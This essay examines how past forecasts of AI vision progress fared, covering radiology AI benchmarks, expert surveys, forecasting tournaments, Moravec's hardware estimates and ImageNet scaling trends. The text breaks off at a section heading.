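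Geoffrey Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. The number of active radiologists in the US has grown by about 10% in ten years, and there is still a large shortage, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune (2026). The Mayo Clinic went from about 260 radiologists to more than 400, even though its radiology department now uses over 250 AI models, according to The Decoder. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, a commentary by Jones (November 2026), adds in its headline that the San Francisco Bay Area is short of 600 imaging technologists. That shortage has little bearing on the forecast, because technologists operate the scanners and do not interpret the results.

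In May 2025 Hinton said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He added that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. The narrower forecast is easier to defend, but it does not support the advice to stop training radiologists.

Much of a radiologist's job is not reading images. The economist Joshua Gans heard Geoff Hinton's 2016 remark in person and found it compelling at the time. In *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, Gans recalls that he and his co-authors later listed five roles that would remain for people, including choosing which images to take, using live images during procedures, and overriding the machine when a doctor has information it lacks.

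Law and cost matter too. Regulators clear medical software for stated uses, and a doctor usually has to take responsibility for the report. But liability could eventually favour using AI. John Halamka of the Mayo Clinic predicted in 2025 that not using AI would be malpractice in five years (New York Times, quoted in New Savanna, 2025).

The time needed to build models also slowed progress on perception itself. Researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy, a laboratory in China, built a separate model for each cancer. Collecting and labelling the cases, then training and checking the model, took at least two or three years each time. At two years per model, a single team covering 146 abdominal conditions one at a time would need almost 300 years.

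### AI against radiologists

Some of those narrow models can do things that radiologists do not attempt. In 2023 the DAMO group published PANDA, a model for detecting pancreatic cancer on CT scans taken without contrast dye, where the disease is almost invisible to the eye. PANDA found 31 lesions that doctors had missed in past scans of 20,530 people, according to 新浪网's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026), a Chinese press report.

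In September 2026 the group and a hospital in Hangzhou published a much broader system, RADAR, in the journal Science. It learned from existing hospital reports. The researchers divided the abdomen into organs and matched each organ with the report sentences about it. RADAR's average accuracy was higher than that of 23 of the 26 radiologists it was compared with, who came from 14 hospitals.

For abdominal CT, Hinton's narrower forecast had arguably come true about five years late, at the ten-year limit he had allowed.

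RADAR's average AUC over 146 conditions was 0.913. AUC is the chance that the system gives a higher score to a random scan with a condition than to a random scan without it. A system with a score like that can still raise many false alarms. If it wrongly flagged each condition in 5% of people without it, someone with none of the 146 would get about seven false findings on average (146 × 0.05), which somebody would have to rule out. When doctors used RADAR as an aid, their sensitivity rose by 10% and their reading time fell by 30.7%.

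General-purpose models started much further behind. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) asked for a single diagnosis from an image alone in 50 difficult cases. Four qualified radiologists averaged 83%, four trainees averaged 45%, and the best model, GPT-5, scored 30%. A month earlier, Morton's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* had reported a study in which the best model matched experts on radiology quiz questions, so the choice of cases matters as much here as in tests of everyday vision.

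In November 2025 the RadLE group reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's new model scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs with more reasoning. With only 50 cases, the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the model's lead over the trainees was uncertain, though its improvement on GPT-5 was much clearer.

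The newest results come from RadLE 2.0, which tested 16 models on 200 cases. Each answer now carries a confidence rating. A confident answer earns up to 10 points if correct and loses up to 10 if wrong, while "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists.

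Both can be true because of the scoring rule. A model that diagnosed 120 of the 200 cases correctly, with full confidence in every answer, would score only 400 because of its 80 errors. If it answered "I don't know" in 60 of those 80 cases, it would score 1,000, slightly more than the radiologists, without diagnosing one more patient correctly. So most of the remaining gap comes from models giving a diagnosis when they should hand the case to someone else. Newer models than these are already in use.

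*ABRA* (2026) separates image reading from the rest of the work more directly, by testing AI agents on two versions of the same tasks in radiology software. In one, the agents receive the correct findings and only have to enter them, and in the other they have to read the images themselves. For marking abnormalities, the success score of Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 1.00 in the first version to 0.02 in the second, and that of GPT-5.4 fell from 0.98 to 0.03. The best of the ten models scored 0.25 in the second version. These agents could operate the software but could not find the lesions, so perception was the obstacle for general models in early 2026.

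### What field data and laboratory tests can each show

Systems in use encounter situations that nobody thought to test. A benchmark of street scenes could omit a police traffic break, and no set of separate images would have revealed that thousands of dark traffic signals in one day could overwhelm Waymo's staff. A single test collection also hides differences between hospitals. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Matches Radiologists in Global Prostate Cancer Screening* that AI models for prostate cancer can match experts in several countries, but that their performance collapses when the scans are poor.

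Only field data can show how a system affects the people who use it. The Decoder reports that in a 2025 Polish study, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before they began using AI regularly, and in 22.4% of those they later did without it. Xiao Wenbo, head of radiology at the hospital that helped develop RADAR, has a similar worry about junior doctors, who write like senior ones only when they have the system. Xiao wants them to read each scan before consulting the AI.

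In a laboratory, researchers can give people and machines the same cases, with known right answers and no remote helper. In practice, a hospital may never find out about a tumour that everyone missed, so the DAMO group had to recheck old scans to find PANDA's 31. Companies also choose where their cars drive and which figures to publish.

A test could show whether perception caused Waymo's errors with closed lanes. Researchers would give drivers and the company's software the same recordings of the approach to a construction zone, without the stored map, and have both mark the cones and the open lanes. If the software found the cones as reliably as the drivers but marked the wrong lanes as open, better vision would not fix the problem.

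## Surveys of researchers and forecasting tournaments

Surveys and forecasting tournaments avoid the survival bias that makes remembered predictions a poor sample, because organisers record everyone's answers before anyone knows the result. Researchers have collected AI forecasts this way since the early 1970s, but few of their questions were about vision.

### The 1973 Delphi study

*Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) was one of the earliest studies to include vision. The four researchers, from Lockheed and the Stanford Research Institute in California, listed products that AI research might lead to and asked specialists when each would exist as a prototype and when it would be on sale. They published the prototype dates in a magazine article for engineers, *Intelligent machines are on the way* (1974).

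The study used the Delphi method, a survey in several rounds. Each expert fills in a questionnaire anonymously, the organisers send back a summary of the group's answers, and each expert can then revise their own. Forty-one AI experts went through three rounds, which took each of them about five hours in total. Three of the products in the study depended partly on vision.

| Product | State of the art in 1974 | Expected prototype |
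|---|---|---|
| A system that identifies anyone by face, fingerprint or voice | Could tell apart 50 to 100 faces, fingerprints or voices | Late 1970s |
| A robot that inspects and assembles products by sight in many kinds of factory | Mostly blind robots repeating preset tasks such as spot welding | About 1980 |
| An automatic diagnostician that takes data directly from patients | Programs that worked from symptoms and test results | About 1980 |

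The date was much too early for faces. In 1991 Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland published one of the best-known early face recognition systems, which they had tested on pictures of only 16 people. The forecast was more accurate for fingerprints, since police forces were searching their fingerprint files by computer in the 1980s. Because the experts gave one date for all three kinds of identification, their forecast could be called a few years early or decades early, depending on how strictly it is judged.

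The robot forecast is even harder to grade because the result depends on what counts as the robot. According to the 1974 article, Hitachi already had a robot that used a television camera to pick objects off a moving conveyor belt, and General Motors had demonstrated a system that used vision to line up a wheel with the studs on its hub. If those prototypes count, the robot existed before the experts made their forecast and six years before the date they gave. But the product was supposed to work in "a wide variety" of factories, and in 2026 Roboflow's customers were still training a separate vision model for each job. By that stricter definition, the robot is more than 45 years late.

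In the entry on the diagnostician, the researchers listed X-ray interpretation among the techniques that engineers had already automated successfully, 42 years before Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists. They must have meant something far more limited than reading scans as a radiologist does.

The researchers also held a workshop for engineers in San Francisco. Its participants agreed that the products pictured in the article were feasible and would probably be available within 15 years, by 1989. They put four more products in the same category, including a machine joined to the visual system and brain of an animal.

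Despite these dates, Firschein and his colleagues cautioned that people tend to overestimate what is possible soon and underestimate what is possible later, and that researchers were "still far from any satisfactory solution" to the problems of machine perception. They also acknowledged problems with their method. Some experts disagreed with the approach and answered half-heartedly. When participants rated their own expertise, true experts were modest and novices were not, so most people ended up as "moderately expert" and the best-informed answers lost their extra weight.

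The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method. In April 1974 it published Sackman's *Delphi Assessment*, which judged the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Experts who see the group's answer may move towards it, so the final round can show more agreement without being more accurate.

Firschein and colleagues also reprinted a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists. Asked when computers would show intelligence at the level of an adult human, 27% said within 20 years, 32% said in 20 to 50 years, and 42% said in more than 50. The 50 years ran out in 2022, so the most cautious answer, which was also the most common, was the best one. Muehlhauser (2016) reports these results in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* and dates the peak of AI hype to between 1956 and 1973. Even then, the typical computer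 scientist was much less excited than the famous quotations suggest. The survey question was about intelligence in general, though, and someone could have expected machines to see long before they could think.

### Three vision milestones in the Grace surveys

In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace emailed people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and asked when AI would reach 32 milestones. She received 352 replies, a 21% response rate. She repeated the questions word for word in the summer of 2022. About 740 people (17%) replied, only 45 of whom had taken part before. The writer Scott Alexander graded both sets of answers in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023).

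Three of the milestones are mainly about vision. The forecasts below are the median years by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of succeeding.

| Milestone | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Alexander's grade in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group unfamiliar objects into classes | Mid-2020 | 2025 | Reached in 2021 |
| See one labelled image of a new object, then recognise it in real scenes | 2024 | 2027 | Not yet reached |
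| Turn a video into a 3D model good enough to show the scene from a new angle | 2026 | 2027 | Reached in 2021 in one table, not yet reached in another |

The 2016 group's forecast for the first milestone was off by about a year at most. If machines could turn videos into usable 3D models by 2021, its forecast for that milestone was five years too late.

Alexander's two tables differ on the 3D milestone, probably because its wording leaves open how good the new view must be. In 2020 researchers published neural radiance fields, a method that learns a scene from photographs taken at known camera positions and draws it from positions in between. A judge could accept that as success, or could require a method that works from an ordinary home video and shows the scene from positions beyond those filmed.

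The forecast for recognising an object from a single picture is just as hard to judge. It was made in 2016 for 2024, and a current vision-language model can do this for some objects. But on Roboflow's collection of specialised tasks, a few examples raised the scores of earlier models by about ten points at most. The forecast was roughly right for everyday objects and may have been too early for parts on a production line.

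In the 2022 survey, the median researcher expected AI to be able to group unfamiliar objects in 2025, although by Alexander's grading it had been able to do so since 2021. Some respondents may have assumed that no milestone on the list could have been reached already. Alexander checked this explanation against five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed, such as answering easily searchable factual questions better than an expert. No AI had reached these when the researchers answered, so that assumption could not have misled them, but the median forecasts were still between four and ten years away.

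Alexander reports that nine of the 2022 milestones came earlier than forecast and none came later. None could have come later, because he was writing in 2023 and the earliest median forecast was 2024. More tellingly, eight of the nine came before the year by which the researchers gave them even a 10% chance. If the researchers had been well calibrated, only about three of the 32 milestones would ever come that early.

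Alexander suspects that many respondents named a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of working out a date. Someone who always answers "six years" will say 2022 in a 2016 survey and 2028 in a 2022 survey. Across all 32 milestones, the median forecast shifted later by three years in the six years between the surveys. The three vision forecasts shifted by four and a half years, three years and one year. Researchers who published at general machine-learning conferences may never have worked on vision, so many of them may have been able to offer only a reasonable-sounding guess.

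### How much the wording mattered

Grace asked some questions in two ways, which gives a rough measure of how firm the answers were. When she asked in 2016 for the year in which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to classify images, the answer was 2020, but the answer was still 50% when she asked for the probability that it could do so by 2026.

The two answers can't both be right. If the chance of success was 50% after four years and the yearly chance stayed constant, it would be about 82% after ten (1 − 0.5^(10/4)). Changing the wording moved the date by six years, which is more than the error in any of the vision forecasts that Alexander could grade. A researcher who used only one wording could therefore find the same experts about right or several years too cautious, depending on which wording it was.

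The effect of wording is larger for more distant events. In 2016 the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2061, but for machines that could do every occupation better and more cheaply it was 2138. A machine that can do every task can do every occupation, so the second date should have been no later than the first. Grace and her colleagues asked again in late 2023, with 2,778 respondents, and the medians were 2047 and 2116, still 69 years apart.

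"Human-level vision" is at least as open to interpretation, and a survey that used the phrase without naming a task would probably produce a similar spread.

### Steinhardt's forecasting contest

Forecasting tournaments try to fix two weaknesses of surveys by asking about exact scores on fixed dates and rewarding accuracy. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people according to the accuracy of their probabilities. Participants predicted the best score any model would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of every year from 2022 to 2025.

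Two of the benchmarks tested vision. One measured accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures, after an attacker had altered the pixels to mislead the model. The other used Something Something v2, a collection of short videos of people handling objects, in which the model has to name the action, such as "pushing something from left to right". The object changes from clip to clip, so recognising the object is not enough. The table gives the crowd's central forecasts for June 2022 and the results.

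| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% | 3.8 points too high |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | 2.3 points too low |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% | 10.4 points too low |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | 37.6 points too low |

The participants had also given a range for each benchmark they thought had a 90% chance of containing the result. Both vision results fell inside the range, though not near the middle, and both text results fell outside. With well-calibrated and independent forecasts, two or more misses in four would happen only about 5% of the time. The software may be part of the reason, because it limited how wide a range people could enter. The incentives were also small. Each benchmark had $5,000 in prizes for all four years, shared among 60 to 70 people, or about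 $20 per person for each forecast.

The crowd forecast vision much better than text, but this may be due more to what happened that year than to the crowd's skill. A forecaster who extends the recent trend will look skilled as long as nobody has a breakthrough. There was one in mathematics, where a Google model called Minerva raised the record on MATH from about 7% to 50%. It was announced on the day the forecasts were due. If a vision model had improved on its rivals as much as AlexNet did in 2012, the vision forecasts might have looked just as poor.

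CIFAR-10 was the only one of the four benchmarks on which the crowd expected too much. This benchmark tests how well a model holds up under attack, which is closer to reliability than to ordinary accuracy. The record reached 74% in 2024, so the score the crowd had expected for June 2022 came at most about two years late.

Steinhardt graded only the MATH and MMLU forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result fell within the Hypermind crowd's range, but the result on MMLU, a set of exam questions, again fell far outside it. Forecasters on Metaculus, another forecasting site, had predicted both quite well. Accuracy may therefore depend on the crowd, and the Hypermind participants' first-year results on vision are weak evidence about forecasters in general.

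### The Metaculus tournament

Metaculus had already run a larger contest. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress, with answers due between six months and more than six years later. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. They covered benchmark scores, computing power, numbers of research papers, and economic measures such as the value of technology companies.

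To check whether the crowd's forecasts tended to be too high or too low, Prieto worked out where each result fell in the crowd's probability distribution. If the crowd gave a 70% chance that a score would be below 85%, for example, and the score turned out to be 85%, the result fell at the 70th percentile. Results for an unbiased crowd should be spread evenly across the percentiles. All 69 results together were spread about evenly. But the crowd tended to underestimate benchmark scores, which fell towards the top of its distributions, and to overestimate computing power and numbers of papers, which fell towards the bottom.

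The biggest surprises included scores on image and text benchmarks, computing power and economic measures. Prieto did not think these were near misses caused by new papers beating the record just before the deadline. He did not calculate a separate result for vision, so the tournament is much stronger evidence that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks in general than that they underestimated progress in vision.

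These results may mean that AI improves quickly on well-defined tests while its effects elsewhere lag behind. That would fit what happened in radiology, where hospitals kept hiring as the models improved. Prieto suggested this interpretation but doubted that his evidence was good enough to support it. The questions about computing power mostly concerned supercomputers for scientific simulations, and the number of new papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines.

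The forecasts were also not very informative. About 30% of them scored worse than a forecast that gave equal probability to every value in the allowed range. The average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on the site. Forecasts due within a year were no more accurate than those due in about two, even though the near future should be easier to predict.

Results on other Metaculus questions point the same way, though less strongly. Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. The site's forecasts beat a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened, by an average of 1.25 points on all questions and 0.88 on those about AI. The smaller margin on AI questions may simply be because the people who write them choose harder ones.

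Metaculus (2020) asked forecasters to predict the top-1 accuracy of the best image classifier on ImageNet, which is the share of pictures for which the model's top-ranked label matches the official one. The question opened on 14 December 2020, has drawn 78 forecasters, and should resolve on 13 December 2026.

The answer will be easy to look up, but errors in ImageNet's original labels will make it hard to interpret. The question accepts new predictions until the day before it resolves, so the final forecast will show little except whether people can look up a score. Grading the forecasts from December 2020 will test whether anyone could predict the result six years ahead.

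### Computer use in the AI Digest survey

The most recent results come from a survey at the start of 2025, in which the publication AI Digest asked how far AI would advance by the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, analysed the 421 responses with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. The organisers recruited respondents mainly through social media and a newsletter. Most had worked in AI or studied it, usually for five years or less, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

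One of the five benchmarks in the survey was OSWorld, a set of 361 simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. A model typically receives screenshots and has to find the right menu or button to click. This only partly tests vision, since a model can read a menu correctly and still choose the wrong command.

When the survey began, the best score was 24.5%. The median forecast for the end of the year was 60%, and the actual score was 72.6%. Epoch AI first reported that score as 66.3%, and its later correction doubled the forecast's error from 6.3 points to 12.6.

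Even this unusually optimistic group underestimated progress in computer use. On the other four benchmarks, which covered software engineering, machine-learning research, cybersecurity and mathematics, the median forecast was almost exactly right on two, about seven points too high on one and 20 points too low on another. The error on OSWorld was larger than most, but the survey doesn't show that vision was the reason. Models may have improved faster than expected at planning their clicks rather than at reading the screen.

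### Too few questions about vision

Since 2016, forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated vision systems' test scores. In 1973, experts predicted too early a date for at least one complete product, a machine that could recognise anyone by face. These findings are compatible because a product has to work in conditions that no benchmark includes, but each depends on only a handful of questions.

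Only three of these forecasts gave an exact score on a test involving vision and can be compared with a published result. They were 3.8 points too high on CIFAR-10 under attack, 2.3 points too low on Something Something v2 and 12.6 points too low on OSWorld. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least two out of three would still be too low half the time. The Grace surveys add three milestones, and judges disagree about whether one of them had happened. The 2022 survey asked about the same milestones again, which added new forecasts but no new events. Prieto's tournament reported a result for benchmarks in general, which included an unknown number of image benchmarks.

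A better test would need far more questions about vision. If seven in ten such forecasts really are too cautious, a researcher would need nearly 50 independent questions to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that from an even split. In practice the number would have to be higher, because a single new model can break records on several benchmarks in the same week, and a crowd that failed to foresee the model would be wrong about all of them.

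## Forecasts from trends in computing power and test scores

Some forecasters calculate a date instead of asking people for one. They measure how fast computers or test scores are improving, choose a level that counts as human, and work out when the trend will reach it. Anyone can repeat the calculation, so when a date turns out wrong, they can usually find the mistake.

### Moravec's retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought AI improved about as fast as its researchers got better hardware. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998), he estimated the computing power of a brain from that of the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood the retina well, and roboticists had written programs that did a similar job.

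1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images a second, so it makes ten million detections a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).
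3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS.
4. Using such a computer to do a person's work makes economic sense once it costs about $1,000. Moravec expected home computers to be powerful enough before 2030.

The forecast date depends on how fast computers improve. AI researchers had machines of about 500 MIPS in 1998 and needed machines 200,000 times as fast, a gap of nearly 18 doublings. At one doubling a year, the pace of the late 1990s, that would take until about 2016. At one every 18 months, as in the 1980s, it would take until 2024, and at one every two years, until 2033.

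The third step is the weakest. Moravec compared the retina and the brain by size, but he also wrote that the retina has about 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion. Scaling by neurons would have given 1 million MIPS, a hundredth of his figure. Because the trend is exponential, even a hundredfold error in the target would move the date by only about ten years, or fewer than seven doublings at 18 months each. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had put the brain at a tenth of his later figure and still expected a $1,000 computer to match it by 2030.

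Moravec's forecast of processing speed was good. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for home computers, went on sale in 2022 for $1,599 and can do about 83 trillion arithmetic operations a second. That is close to the 100 trillion instructions a second he thought were needed, though the two units are only roughly comparable. His forecast of memory was much too optimistic. He estimated that the brain holds 100 terabytes and expected computer memory to keep pace with speed, but the card has 24 gigabytes, about one four-thousandth of that.

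Moravec also predicted that manufacturers would have large computers at the factory learn from big training sets, then copy the results into many smaller machines. Vision systems are now made in much the same way.

The calculation predicts when hardware will be powerful enough, but it doesn't predict when machines will see as well as people. Moravec knew this, and his article *Rise of the Robots* predicted that robots would start to rival human intelligence in 2050, two decades after the hardware was ready. In an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), he wrote that intelligence also needs terabytes of accumulated knowledge, but he had no trend from which to forecast how fast machines would acquire it.

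Training AlexNet, the 2012 ImageNet winner, took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. A 1,000-MIPS desktop computer from 1999 would have needed about 15 years to do this, so Moravec was right that hardware had held vision back. The Toronto team trained it in five or six days on two graphics cards, with about 1% of the computing power Moravec had estimated for a brain. They also needed 1.2 million labelled photographs, which his calculation left out.

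His figures also help explain the delays at MIT. According to Moravec, AI researchers had only about 1 MIPS to work with from 1960 to 1990. In the 1990s, programs that found solid objects in clutter took about an hour on a 10-MIPS machine. Even if Papert's summer workers had written such a program in 1966, the computers of the time would have needed at least ten hours for each picture.

### Error as a power of computing

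Moravec's trend described machines without linking them to performance, whereas a scaling curve relates a system's error to the data or computing used to train it. The relationship is often a power law, so each halving of the error multiplies the computing needed by the same amount. If the computing needed is proportional to the *k*th power of the factor by which error falls, that amount is 2*ᵏ*.

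In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues argued that halving a network's error should take at least 16 times as much computing (*k* ≥ 4). Statistical theory implies that it takes at least four times as much data. The network has to grow along with the data, and the computing needed for training depends on the two multiplied together. On ImageNet they found a much steeper curve, with *k* at about nine, so halving the error would take about 512 times as much computing, with a margin of error from 128 to about 15,000 times.

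They used the curve to estimate the cost of future records in top-1 error, which counts only a model's first guess. The best model in 2020 had an error of 11.5%, and the curve implied that reaching 5% would take 100,000 times as much computing and cost about $100 billion. A second type of curve, on which computing rises exponentially as error falls, fitted the existing results about as well but gave a cost of 10¹⁹ dollars, about 100 million times as much.

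Even the lower estimate is sensitive to the exponent *k*. Going from 11.5% to 5% is a 2.3-fold improvement, so a *k* of nine gives a factor of only about 1,800 (2.3⁹). The factor of 100,000 fits a *k* of about 14, which the researchers got when they measured computing by the hardware used. With *k* at nine and the same starting cost of about $1 million, the final cost would be around $2 billion.

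In *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (2021), Thompson and his colleagues noted that if recent gains continued, the error rate would fall to 5% by 2025. They did not expect anyone to pay $100 billion to get there, and argued that progress would stall unless researchers found more efficient methods.

### How much better methods save

Researchers were already finding more efficient methods. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that training a network to AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted a model to the accuracy, year, computing and number of training images of 124 vision systems. They estimated that better methods halve the computing needed for a given accuracy every nine months, though the halving time could be anywhere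 from four to 25 months.

That uncertainty greatly affects a long projection. Cutting the computing power needed by a factor of 100,000 takes about 17 halvings. If each takes nine months, better methods alone would make up the whole difference by about 2033. If each takes four months, the date is 2026, and if each takes 25 months, it is about 2055. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that their model may not hold far outside the range of their data, and that they cannot tell from the data whether the pace has been constant.

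They also estimated how much methods, computing and data each contributed to the improvement. The shares depend on the order in which one updates the three, so they averaged over every possible order. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, a network from 2015, methods accounted for 65% of the improvement and computing for the rest. From ResNet-50 to a much larger 2022 model, methods accounted for 34%, computing for 41% and data for 25%.

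Better methods had mostly reduced the computing needed for training, with no clear reduction in the data needed. Hestness, Ardalani and Diamos (2019) projected that training sets would have to grow by a factor of 33 to 971 to reach the accuracies experts were aiming for. A set the size of ImageNet would have to grow to between about 40 million and 1.2 billion pictures, far too many to label by hand. CLIP later avoided hand labelling by learning from captions.

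### What happened to the 5% target

The error rate on ImageNet did not fall to 5% by 2025. The lowest recorded rate was 9.0% when Thompson and colleagues revised *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* in July 2022, and it was still 9.0% in May 2026 on the leaderboard *ImageNet-1k, still the deciding test* (Codesota, 2026). Thompson and colleagues were right that the trend would not simply continue, but the cost of computing is probably not the main reason it didn't.

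Errors in ImageNet's labels are a bigger obstacle. For *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), Kisel, Volkov and colleagues asked trained annotators to relabel 31,250 ImageNet pictures from 625 categories, leaving out most of the wildlife that only experts can identify. The original label was not among the new ones for 9.6% of the pictures, and another 4.3% showed nothing on ImageNet's list of categories.

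A model that always agreed with these annotators would therefore score at most about 86% on the original labels, apart from lucky guesses. The best model tested scored 90%, which it could do only by repeating some of the original mistakes. To reach 95%, a model would have to give the original label for at least 8.9% of the pictures even though the annotators had rejected it. The new labels also contain mistakes. When annotators rechecked a set of pictures on which GPT-4o had disagreed with them, they adopted or added GPT-4o's answer about half the time.

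In 2022, the best models had an error rate of under 3% on an answer key that accepts any valid label. The 2020 models would also have scored better with that key, so this result doesn't quite mean that the best models beat the 5% target three years early.

The revised paper raised *k* from nine to 12.5, so halving the error would take more than 5,000 times as much computing. Label errors may be part of the reason for the increase. They limit how high scores can go, and extra computing hardly improves scores near that limit, so a power law fitted to those results will overestimate the computing that progress requires.

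### A halving that could not last

The winning top-5 errors from the ImageNet challenge show how such a limit breaks a trend. In 2014 the error fell by 43%, from 11.7% to 6.7%, so a forecaster could reasonably have expected it to halve every year. A more cautious forecaster could have fitted a constant rate to all five results since 2010 and expected a fall of 31% a year.

A third forecaster might have allowed for bad labels. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of the pictures have labels that no good system would guess in five attempts. Then only the other 5.7 percentage points of error can halve each year, and the error *n* years after 2014 is 1 + 5.7 × 0.5*ⁿ* per cent.

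| | 2015 | 2017 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every year | 3.4% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.003% |
| Falling by 31% a year | 5.2% | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| Halving towards a floor of 1% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Result | 3.6% | 2.3% | 1.3% | |

The contest ended in 2017, so the 2019 result is from Noisy Student, a Google model tested on ImageNet's validation pictures.

The forecast that error would halve every year was almost exactly right for 2015, but the actual error in 2017 was nearly three times what it predicted. The cautious forecast was the least accurate of the three for 2015 and the most accurate for 2017, so accuracy in the first year was a poor guide to which curve would hold up.

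A floor on the error rate cannot fully explain the miss in 2017, because Noisy Student later got well below 2.3%. Progress had also slowed for other reasons. By 2019, the cautious curve and the curve with a floor both gave 1.2%, so it was impossible to tell from the scores alone whether there was a floor.

If the error rate had kept halving every year, a system would make only about three mistakes on the contest's 100,000 test pictures by 2025. But Kisel and colleagues found 1,345 pictures with no valid label among the 31,250 they checked. A system can be marked correct on such a picture only by guessing its wrong label, so three mistakes would be an absurd target. A forecaster could have found this limit in 2014 by checking a few hundred labels by hand, but not by fitting the curve more carefully.

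### Task lengths in software, computer use and driving

Percentage scores cannot rise above 100, so METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which has no upper limit. The time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) compared time horizons across several fields, which gives some evidence on whether progress in text carries over to vision.

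| Field | Time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics and science questions | About 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's driver-assistance software | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

Computer use was about two years behind the text-based fields but improving at a similar rate. Poor vision accounted for part of the difference. On OSWorld, where models work from screenshots, an earlier analysis found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of failures. But horizons were also short on WebArena, where models could read the text and structure of a web page, so better vision alone would not have eliminated the difference.

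OSWorld scores have since risen about as fast as the trend implied. The best model's score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025, just past the 72.4% that people had scored. METR assumed that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. Under that assumption, if all the tasks were equally long, the 2025 gain would equal 3.5 doublings of the time horizon, or one every three to four months. This is a rough estimate from two scores, and some of the gain must have come from better planning.

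Driving improved much more slowly. METR used surveys and tracking apps to estimate how far Tesla's software drove between disengagements, when the driver takes over. That distance doubled every 20 months. At that rate, a tenfold improvement takes five and a half years, compared with just over one year at a doubling time of four months. Driving was the only field measured in ordinary use instead of on a benchmark, which may account for some of the difference. Drivers may also use the software mainly where they expect it to work.

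The driving trend was also a poor guide to when a service would start. By August 2026, Tesla's Austin taxis appeared to be running without supervisors, although the trend implied an improvement of only about 1.6 times since July 2025. The software may have improved faster than the trend, but Tesla could also have chosen easier streets or accepted more risk.

Length is a poor measure of difficulty for questions about video. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes and 67% of those about videos lasting 30 minutes to an hour. When METR tested a smaller model on 3,000 questions and counted only the length of the relevant parts of each video, length made almost no difference to accuracy. A question about a long video may depend on a single moment, while a longer software task usually has more steps that can go wrong.

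Many tests of sight have the same problem. GPT-6 Astra failed about a third of the questions in HumanSightBench, all of which people could answer within a minute. This shows that a task can be very short for a person and still be difficult for a model that can do programming tasks that take people hours. The results don't give a time horizon for vision, however, because of how the questions were selected.

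In 2025, METR suggested that fields with horizons of seconds or minutes might reach days or weeks by 2030. It has since updated only the software trend. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, but people had been timed on only five of the 31 longest. Measurements above 16 hours were unreliable as of May 2026 because the tests had too few long tasks, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For other fields, the page still refers readers to the 2025 comparison, which included only one benchmark of computer use from screenshots.

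## Why forecasts of vision are often too early, and sometimes too late

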